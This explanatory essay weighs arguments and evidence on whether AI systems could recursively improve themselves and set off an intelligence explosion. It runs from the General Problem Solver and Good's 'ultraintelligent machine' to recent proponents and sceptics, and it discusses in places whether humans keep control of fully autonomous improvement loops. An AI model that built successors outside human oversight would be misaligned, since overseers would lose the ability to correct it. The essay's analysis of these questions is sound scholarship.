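# Could a general problem-solving machine plan and improve itself, and how soon? The argument, the evidence and the forecasts

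## The argument from general problem solving to self-improvement

General problem solving is the ability to handle many kinds of problems, including ones that a system's makers did not build or train it for. Researchers have tried to give machines this ability since the 1950s. For almost as long, some of them have concluded that such a machine can also work on making better machines. If it succeeds, its successor can do the same, and artificial intelligence (AI) might then improve much faster than it does when people alone do the research. Much of the disagreement about how soon very powerful AI could arrive, and how much warning society would get, is about whether that conclusion is correct.

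Written out, the argument has six steps:

1. A machine can solve problems of arbitrary kinds.
2. Making plans and finding the resources to carry them out are such problems, so the machine can do both.
3. Designing better AI is such a problem too, so the machine can work on it, alone or together with people.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier.
5. This could happen soon, perhaps within a few years.
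6. Society should therefore start to prepare early.

The strength of the first half of the argument depends on what "arbitrary" means. If it means "every", the claims about planning and AI design follow, since both are problems, but no machine can solve every problem. Some have no solution, and others would take too long to compute. The claim that people defend is weaker. It says that a machine could handle a very wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. That range might not include running a two-year project or inventing a better training method, just as many people who are good at most things could not run a laboratory. If this weaker claim is true, it makes the claims about planning and AI design more likely, but each still needs its own evidence. Finding resources is further complicated because other people usually own them, so a machine could correctly work out that it needs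 more computer chips and still not get any.

However generality is defined, it does not follow that each improvement makes the next one easier. That depends on how much harder it becomes to improve AI as the easy ideas run out, and the difficulty could grow faster than the ability of even a very general solver. Timing is a separate question, which depends on current capabilities and trends. Whether to prepare early also depends on the consequences of preparing too early or too late. Someone could support early preparation while putting the chance of a rapid speed-up at 10%, or oppose it while thinking the speed-up nearly certain, because they believe nothing useful can be done yet.

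### The General Problem Solver

The first serious attempt at a general problem-solving machine began in 1957, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon started work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They had already written a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, but all its methods and knowledge were specific to logic, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a single system that could work across many subjects, and in ways that resembled human thinking.

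Their paper in Computers and Automation (1959) defines a problem broadly, as any situation in which a solver wants some outcome and does not immediately know how to attain it. GPS could take on any problem that people could state in terms of objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In mathematics, the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference. Newell, Shaw and Simon pointed out that programming also fits this format. The objects are possible contents of a computer's memory, the operators are instructions, and the problem is to find a sequence of instructions that leads from one memory state to another. This is a small version of the claim that designing better AI is one more problem for the machine. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General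 Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, mentions first steps towards the Heuristic Coder, a GPS-like program for writing programs.

The core of GPS was a method called means-ends analysis: compare the current state with the goal, pick an operator that reduces the difference, and, if that operator cannot yet apply, make its missing conditions into a new goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. Norvig, in *Paradigms of AI Programming*, turned the illustration into a working program, a simplified reconstruction of GPS. The starting state is that the son is at home, the car needs a battery, and the parent has money and a phone book. The program then works backwards from the goal:

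- The son is at home and should be at school. Driving removes this difference, but driving requires a working car.
- The new goal is a working car. A repair shop can install a battery, provided that the shop knows about the problem and has received payment.
- The new goal is a shop that knows about the problem. Telling the shop requires a phone call, the call requires the number, and the number requires a phone book, which the parent has.

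The program now has an action it can carry out, and it works through the steps in order: look up the number, call the shop, explain the problem, pay, have the battery installed, drive to school. When Norvig took the phone book out of the starting state, the program found no solution. When he started it with a working car, the only action it needed was driving to school.

This small example shows why people expect a general problem solver to look for resources. The goals of obtaining a battery and a phone number arose because the final goal required them, not because anyone gave them to the program. The same would happen with money, hardware or information in a larger plan.

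The original GPS worked on more formal material. In the 1959 paper, it proves the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 through 33 goals and subgoals, using the same methods it applied to symbolic logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program "general" because its methods were separate from the subject matter. Simon expected machines to match the whole range of human problem solving "in a visible future".

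They did not reach that goal with GPS, partly because people had to do so much before the program could start. For symbolic logic they supplied twelve operators, six kinds of difference between expressions, a table showing which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. According to Newell's guide, the general core of the 1963 version took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. Logic needed roughly 2,100 more, and a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river needed 900. Those were the only two subjects that this version covered in full. Laird and Rosenbloom make the more damaging point that a key insight in solving any problem is knowing which actions and which features of the situation matter, and in GPS a programmer supplied that insight. In the school example, somebody had already decided that phone books were relevant and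 the colour of the car was not.

The other reason is that the search space grows too fast. If ten operators are available at each step, a solution of twelve steps is one sequence among a trillion. Newell, Shaw and Simon described problem solving as a battle between methods of selection and an exponentially expanding space of possibilities. One of their methods was planning, in which GPS stripped the details from a problem, solved the simpler version, and used that solution as a guide to the full one. If a plan splits the twelve steps into three independent stretches of four, each stretch has 10,000 possible sequences, so there are only 30,000 to search. But a plan that works in outline can fail in detail, as the first plan did in their worked example.

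Faster computers do not overcome the method's limits. Norvig notes that for many problems, the time needed to find an exact solution grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Nobody has proved that faster methods are impossible, but nobody has found one. If such a problem would take a trillion years, a thousand computers, each a thousand times faster, would still need a million years. Norvig concludes that GPS was "not a very general problem solver at all", because it could switch subjects easily but could not solve many interesting problems in any of them.

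It usually helps to accept a good solution instead of the best one, and to know which moves are worth trying. A trigonometry student, for example, learns to turn everything into sines and cosines. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that GPS would have to learn rules of this kind for itself, but the only learning they could report was a way to work out which operators affect which differences. A method that applies to everything is easy to build, and GPS had one in the 1950s. It is harder to supply the knowledge that makes the method work on a particular problem, and a machine is general in a useful sense only if it can acquire most of that knowledge without a programmer.

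### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known early argument that problem solving could lead to self-improvement came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Today "intelligence explosion" usually means an AI-driven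 speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

By Good's definition, the machine beats everyone at everything intellectual, including designing machines, so he had no need to show that skill at other problems carries over to design. This assumes much more than a machine that solves many kinds of problems. Good did not think the computers of the time were close to that in every respect. In a remark in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he said that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people have the advantage in imagination. A real system could match people at a great many tasks and still lack whatever design requires.

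Even with that starting point, Good's definition and his remark about design support at most one round of improvement. An explosion needs many rounds, so the argument also depends on an implicit premise that the design step can be repeated, with a worthwhile gain each time.

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends partly on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, on whatever scale one chooses, and each successor does the same, then after 50 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Good's explicit premises are compatible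 with both series. They also don't specify how long a generation takes, and even a steady 10% gain would not be an explosion if each generation took a decade.

This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, with or without people involved. In Good's version, people had no part after the first machine. Versions with people are easier to start, because the AI only has to help with part of the work, but the human part may limit the pace.

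### Today's models, agents and AI research

Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. AI developers have mostly taken another route. A present-day AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and let a training procedure adjust them, rather than writing knowledge into them by hand.

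In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in existing text. Software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and many patterns of reasoning, because these help it predict the text. In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. This works best where a computer can check success, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests.

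Training removes much of the hand-encoding that limited the General Problem Solver (GPS), because nobody has to write a table of operators for chemistry or tax law. It also helps with search, since a trained model tends to propose promising moves first. But the number of possible sequences of moves still grows exponentially, and only tests can show how well learned knowledge works on problems unlike those in training.

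A model by itself takes in text, images or sound and produces an output. An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. It gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, the model produces an action, and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, read the error message, open the relevant file, change a line and run the tests again. This looks rather like means-ends analysis, except that nobody has listed the possible differences and operators in advance. Developers can also run many copies of the model at once and divide a job among them.

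An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works. It can keep notes and use better tools, but lasting improvement of the model itself takes further training. In practice, then, "self-improvement" mostly means AI doing some of the research that leads to the next model, and rarely means a system rewriting itself as it works.

That research begins with ideas, for instance that a different way of adjusting the weights would let a model learn more from the same text. Someone then writes the code and tests the idea on small models against the existing method. Many ideas fail at this stage, and some that work on small models do not improve large ones. The remaining ideas go into a full training run, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. During and after training, researchers measure what the model can do, look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and try to work out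 which changes helped.

An AI agent may be far better at some of this than at the rest. Code is a natural place to start, because tests give quick feedback. Research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments, is harder to train, since months may pass before anyone knows whether a choice was good. Experiments also need compute, the hardware and processing time for training, testing and running AI. A clever idea can reduce the amount needed but not eliminate it. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and the stages don't overlap. An agent that wrote all the code instantly would make the project about 1.7 times as fast, and the researchers would spend the remaining time choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results.

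## The view that self-improvement could speed up AI sharply within a few years

If AI agents could write code, choose experiments and interpret the results, people would no longer set the pace of AI research. Some researchers, including senior staff at leading AI companies, think this could happen within a few years and make AI progress many times faster. Their reasoning goes back to Good, but it draws on how AI companies now work and no longer starts from a machine that beats everyone at everything.

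### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states Good's argument more carefully in *The Singularity*. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is that people will build AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that.

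Each step of the argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. If machines turn out to be bad at designing better machines, the argument fails, because a lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted, the conclusion would be close to trivial, since it would say only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers leaves open whether a shortage of resources is a defeater. This is a problem today because a shortage of chips is one of the main reasons to doubt a fast speed-up.

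Good began with an ultraintelligent machine, whereas Chalmers also argues that people can build one. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Whether they can go beyond the human level depends on the method. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to make it yield geniuses. A perfect software copy of a brain might also stop at the human level. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning procedure or continue the training. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so this part of the argument has aged well.

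The last step depends on a premise that Good left implicit, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if the gains shrink with each generation, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that the argument works if the thesis holds for just one type of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

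Chalmers also shows that the argument requires only a self-amplifying capacity, not general intelligence. A capacity is self-amplifying if systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability might be an example. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. An AI company could therefore start the process with a system that is very good at AI research and unremarkable at much else.

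None of this implies that anything will happen within a few years. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than one-half.

Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" that does give short timescales. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule out an endless series. The example also ignores the time needed to manufacture a new chip, which would not halve just because the designers think twice as fast. Present-day proponents mostly avoid the manufacturing problem by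 starting with software.

### An automated research workforce

The most detailed recent case for this view is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), where R&D means research and development. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic and the University of Virginia; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity. Those who work at AI companies can see results that outsiders cannot, but their employers gain when investors believe that AI is about to improve quickly. However, the authors also ask governments to constrain those employers, which makes a promotional motive less likely.

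As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, roughly the number of good human researchers it would take to do the same work. This workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI researchers, and they find a way to run the same model with half the computation. The same chips can now run two million researchers, without any hiring, training or construction, and all of them can look for the next improvement.

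Chan and colleagues acknowledge that older technologies have feedback loops too. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, for instance, and this has not caused an explosion. They think AI could differ because it could take over more of the work. A chip-design tool that speeds up one stage leaves the other stages taking as long as before, but if AI did nearly all the stages, each software advance would speed up nearly all of the research.

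Proponents expect software to come first mainly because the feedback is fast. A company can use a better algorithm in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction. AI research is also mostly digital, so it needs no robots or laboratories. As Leopold Aschenbrenner put it in the Situational Awareness essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." Much of the work has clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs faster, so an agent can make a change, test it and keep what works. This applies better to code than to research taste. AI companies also have detailed records of their own work to learn from and a strong commercial reason to automate it before their competitors do.

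Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce by counting tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model produces. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI agents working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens on average, which they treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the equivalent of 20 million researchers' work. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands.

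The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it cost a hundred times as much, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000, which is still far more than any company employs. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to these researchers, leaving none for customers.

The effect of such a workforce is harder to predict. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which there are a tenth as many researchers or they work at a tenth of the speed. AI progress would then probably slow dramatically, which is good evidence that researchers' time matters today. But if the number of chips for experiments stayed fixed, having ten times as many researchers might speed up progress much less than losing nine-tenths of them would slow it down.

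The number of AI systems doing research could also grow quickly. The paper cites estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the number of AI systems doing research grew at those rates, it would increase a hundredfold in about two years at the slow end and about eight months at the fast end. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so a hundredfold increase would take longer with software improvements alone.

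### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow or stop the feedback loop. The first is diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easy ideas, it takes more work to sustain the same rate of progress, as has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Large numbers of researchers also duplicate each other's work, and some problems are hard to divide among them. Historical data suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to more than offset these effects, but in two of the three areas of AI research studied, the estimates are uncertain enough that progress could fade instead.

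Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training. The limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. A small experiment may reveal little about what works at full scale, though researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones and might get better at it. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on such text in mathematics and coding, and it also suits much of AI research. It suits biology less well because feedback there often comes from slow and expensive experiments.

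Some tasks may resist automation. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to tenfold. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They have no data on which tasks will remain or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

Finally, some processes are slow no matter how many researchers there are. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so if each AI must be trained this way before it can build its successor, a new generation cannot appear every week. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training. How far either approach can go is unknown.

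The paper mostly considers these frictions one at a time, and its calculation of how fast progress could accelerate leaves out limits on compute and data. Self-improvement could continue despite any one of the four frictions but still stall when all of them act together. For example, a workforce that had overcome diminishing returns might have millions of good ideas but too little compute to test them.

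### What the proponents call possible and what they call likely

Chan and colleagues are much more confident about automation than about an explosion. They write that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research and development within a few years, "and possibly all of it". They say that an explosion could happen and that a "coherent pathway" to one fits the existing evidence, but they give no probability. Their claim about an explosion is fairly modest, because the evidence also fits some outcomes without one.

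They also say that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, meaning that AI cannot yet keep accelerating progress without more human researchers or compute. They think the newest systems are probably getting close. The paper's most widely quoted figure, that a year's worth of progress could take about five weeks, is for a scenario in which AI has fully automated the research, the returns to research effort stay as high as past data suggest, and nothing else slows progress.

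Summaries can easily leave out these conditions. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first reports the paper as saying that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, the article reports more accurately that the paper describes such an explosion as far from certain.

An explosion inside AI companies might also take a while to change the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far better than people at most things would have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators.

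### Disagreements among people who hold this view

Some AI executives say the process has already begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), and Elon Musk has said much the same. They seem to mean that AI has begun speeding up its own development. Chalmers uses "singularity" for a series of machines that leads to superintelligence, which has not happened. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

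Others expect AI to take over its own development soon, but say less about how much faster progress would become. Clark thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so without help, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This forecast is about autonomy rather than speed. A system could build its successor without help and still take as long as a human team, for instance because both have to wait for the same training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this fully autonomous case, and says that it is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

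Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue until AI reaches recursive self-improvement, with systems increasingly driving their own development over the next few years. He adds that this does not mean he thinks greatly accelerating the research is right. He also puts more weight on hardware than the software-driven scenario does. He describes new algorithms as largely discoveries made along the way as computing power grows, and writes that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". If that remains true when AI does the research, a company with a fixed stock of chips would run out of improvements sooner than the software-driven scenario suggests.

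Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also signed the Chan paper, give a more conditional version of this view in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expect progress to become much faster soon after AI can do every task in AI research and development, because companies could then run far more AI researchers than there are human ones. They also think, tentatively, that the pace would keep rising on the same hardware. Someone who accepts all this could still think that full automation is decades away, and so expect no explosion soon. In his essay, Aschenbrenner is much less tentative and describes superintelligence as arriving "before we know it".

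People who agree that AI will help build better AI can also expect very different results. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover explosions, cases where the gains soon fizzle out, and cases where AI only multiplies the speed of research by a fixed amount. If AI made research three times as fast and the pace then stayed there, a company would do nine years' work in three. That would be a sharp speed-up, but it would not compress years of progress into months.

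## The view that progress will stay gradual

Most people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming still expect AI to keep improving, and some expect it to improve faster than almost any earlier technology. They think progress will stay near its current trend or speed up somewhat, but not enough to fit years of progress into months. Their reasons differ, so evidence that refuted one could have no bearing on another.

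### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In Chollet's summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and people's surroundings currently limit them more than their brains do. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little. Chollet therefore rejects the argument's first step, that a machine can solve problems of arbitrary kinds, and its fourth, that each improvement makes the next one easier.

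He uses the history of science to argue against the fourth step. Science improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet in his view it has advanced at a steady pace even as the effort going into it grew enormously. According to a summary of the essay in Mind Matters (2018), he expects AI and civilisation to raise human intelligence at the same linear pace.

Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that this was a good description of how a human would look to a chimpanzee. Chollet could respond that a human raised alone would not get much further than the chimpanzee, and that the difference comes from culture, which took thousands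 of years to build up. But an AI model is trained on a large part of what people have written down, so it doesn't start from nothing.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He called the theorem trivial. Real problems, including the design of AI, are not random, so a method can do well on them by exploiting their structure.

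Chollet's argument from the steady progress of science is harder to answer. Suppose each advance takes twice as much research as the one before. A fixed workforce that needs one year for the first advance needs two for the next and four for the one after. If the workforce doubles with each advance, every advance takes a year, which matches the steady progress Chollet describes. Now suppose the researchers are AI systems, and each advance triples the number a company can run. The second advance then takes eight months and the third a little over five. Steady progress from rising effort is therefore compatible with an explosion if effort starts to grow fast enough. Scientific advances have never been able to multiply the number of researchers like this, so the history of science can't show what would happen if they could.

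Recent AI systems fit Chollet's claim that intelligence is tied to particular situations better than his claim that progress will stay gradual. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but cannot edit his videos. Chollet's first claim would lead us to expect roughly this unevenness. It is only weak evidence for gradual progress, though, because Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a system that is good at designing better systems. A few years of progress far above trend, without a matching rise in staff and chips, would be strong evidence against Chollet.

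### A growth rate that has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects mainly to the fourth step, which assumes that their intelligence then keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

Even exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares Bostrom's model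 with one from 1960 that extended the growth of the world's population and reached an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and projections now level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and that what we know about research is evidence against it. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept improving its chips only by spending far more on research. He argues that replacing the researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He adds that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, and that hardware eventually runs into limits on energy, capital and the size of atoms.

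His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people believe.

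Thorstad also uses this to answer Chalmers's thesis that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers's evidence is that Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also mixes up intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

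I think these points succeed against the strongest versions of the hypothesis and do less against weaker ones.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports Thorstad on hyperbolic growth. Ord shows that a curve can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time (the time one round of improvement takes) shrinks rapidly towards zero. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity. A bottleneck that capped the speed-up at tenfold would rule out Bostrom's curve but still allow ten years of progress in one year.

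Many models that predict an explosion already include diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges, so diminishing returns don't settle the question either. In their model for Forethought, for example, Eth and Davidson use data to judge whether diminishing returns are stronger than the feedback from better AI researchers. Whether a gain counts as linear also depends on the scale. In chess ratings, each additional 400 points means roughly ten times better odds against the same opponent, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

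Thorstad expects some periods of rapid growth, so one very fast year would not refute him. Several generations of AI, each built mainly by the one before and each bringing a gain at least as large as the previous gain, would be strong evidence against his view.

### Is today's feedback loop strong enough?

Thorstad argues mostly from the history of other technologies, while Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses data from the AI companies. Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who predicted cheap solar power early and accurately. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman at some narrow tasks. But he claims that even a fully autonomous loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On present evidence, he therefore rejects the fourth step and the idea that an explosion is close.

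The case for gradual progress starts with evidence that AI models do less well at real work than on tests. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had suggested. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens, even if the extra tokens caused the whole increase.

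Naam then argues that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources, for training models and for letting them think longer. Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to keeping up the current rate of progress, and Naam takes this as a sign that AI's help is partly going into offsetting the growing difficulty. Combining the estimates, he finds that the loop is much too weak to sustain itself. In a simplified example, if the loop is five times too weak, a 10% improvement leads to only a further 2%, and the gains soon die out.

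A company might try to make up for a weak loop by running millions of agents, but Naam thinks this would mostly make the work faster. In the experiments he cites, each added agent soon helps much less on harder problems, and the total gain may level off. He says himself that the evidence is thin, and his comparison extrapolates from small groups of agents to a billion. His view also fits badly with OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents.

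The figures on tokens and experiments are good evidence that token use is a poor measure of research progress, but weaker evidence of how much progress AI has caused. Experiments need chips, so a company with a limited supply could not run 124 times as many, however good its agents were. The count of experiments also leaves out their quality. If agents helped researchers pick better experiments, progress could rise by more than 1.6 times.

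Later evidence has weakened one claim in Naam's September post, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, points out that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data that are not public. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Both findings could be correct, since AI might double the pace of research once, at rising cost, without producing a loop that keeps going by itself.

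That doesn't refute Naam's main claim, but fairly ordinary measurements could. If progress kept accelerating while spending on chips and staff stayed flat, his estimate would be wrong. He says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

### Invention, application and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the limits on the pace of progress lie mostly outside the laboratory. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt those applications. Each happens at its own speed, and institutions slow the last two. A hospital, for example, might have to test a diagnostic system, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better model helps patients.

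Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against the claim that the consequences will arrive within a few years. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the opposing view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone could accept the first two and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the third.

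Narayanan has since applied similar reasoning to AI research, in a note on a chart of how much of its work Anthropic has automated. He writes that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither amounts to faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people the work between those tasks. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas.

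Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on the weaknesses of current agents, which he says could soon disappear. He regards the human bottleneck as useful because it gives people a chance to stay in control. He would rather regulate fully closed loops than limit compute, so he does not reject outright the sixth step, early preparation.

The best reply is that an AI company can use a better method in its own research without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Institutional delay is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could improve inside the company, even if it helps predict how fast things change outside.

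Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates a program that looks for discoveries by testing hypotheses one after another. More intelligent programs choose the most productive hypothesis more often, but a test takes the same time for every program. In a purely digital setting, a program that chose well 90% of the time finished 8.6 times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time. When ten of the hundred useful hypotheses required slow authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. When tests were a hundred times slower, to represent physical experiments, even a program that always chose well took 902 units of time instead of 9.4. The limit on the advantage comes partly from Luuk's assumption that intelligence cannot make a test quicker or cheaper, whereas clever researchers often find quicker tests.

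Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider their view if hospitals, courts and ordinary firms reorganised themselves around new AI abilities within months. If a company took people out of the work between tasks and then made progress much faster, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan's more recent claim.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what is supposed to be improving itself. Today's models mostly help to build their successors. A company's staff choose the goals and the training takes place in its data centres, so arguably the company is improving itself, rather than the model.

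Salvaggio himself worries about the signal used to judge whether a self-improvement loop is making progress. Reinforcement learning has made models much stronger where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and he thinks tests of AI research tend to use the same kind of problem. Success on such problems doesn't show that models can decide which questions are worth asking. He cites a study in which agents working on questions from unpublished research papers handled the engineering but did not use feedback well or abandon approaches that were clearly failing. Many copies of one model may also lack the variety that a loop needs, and he compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

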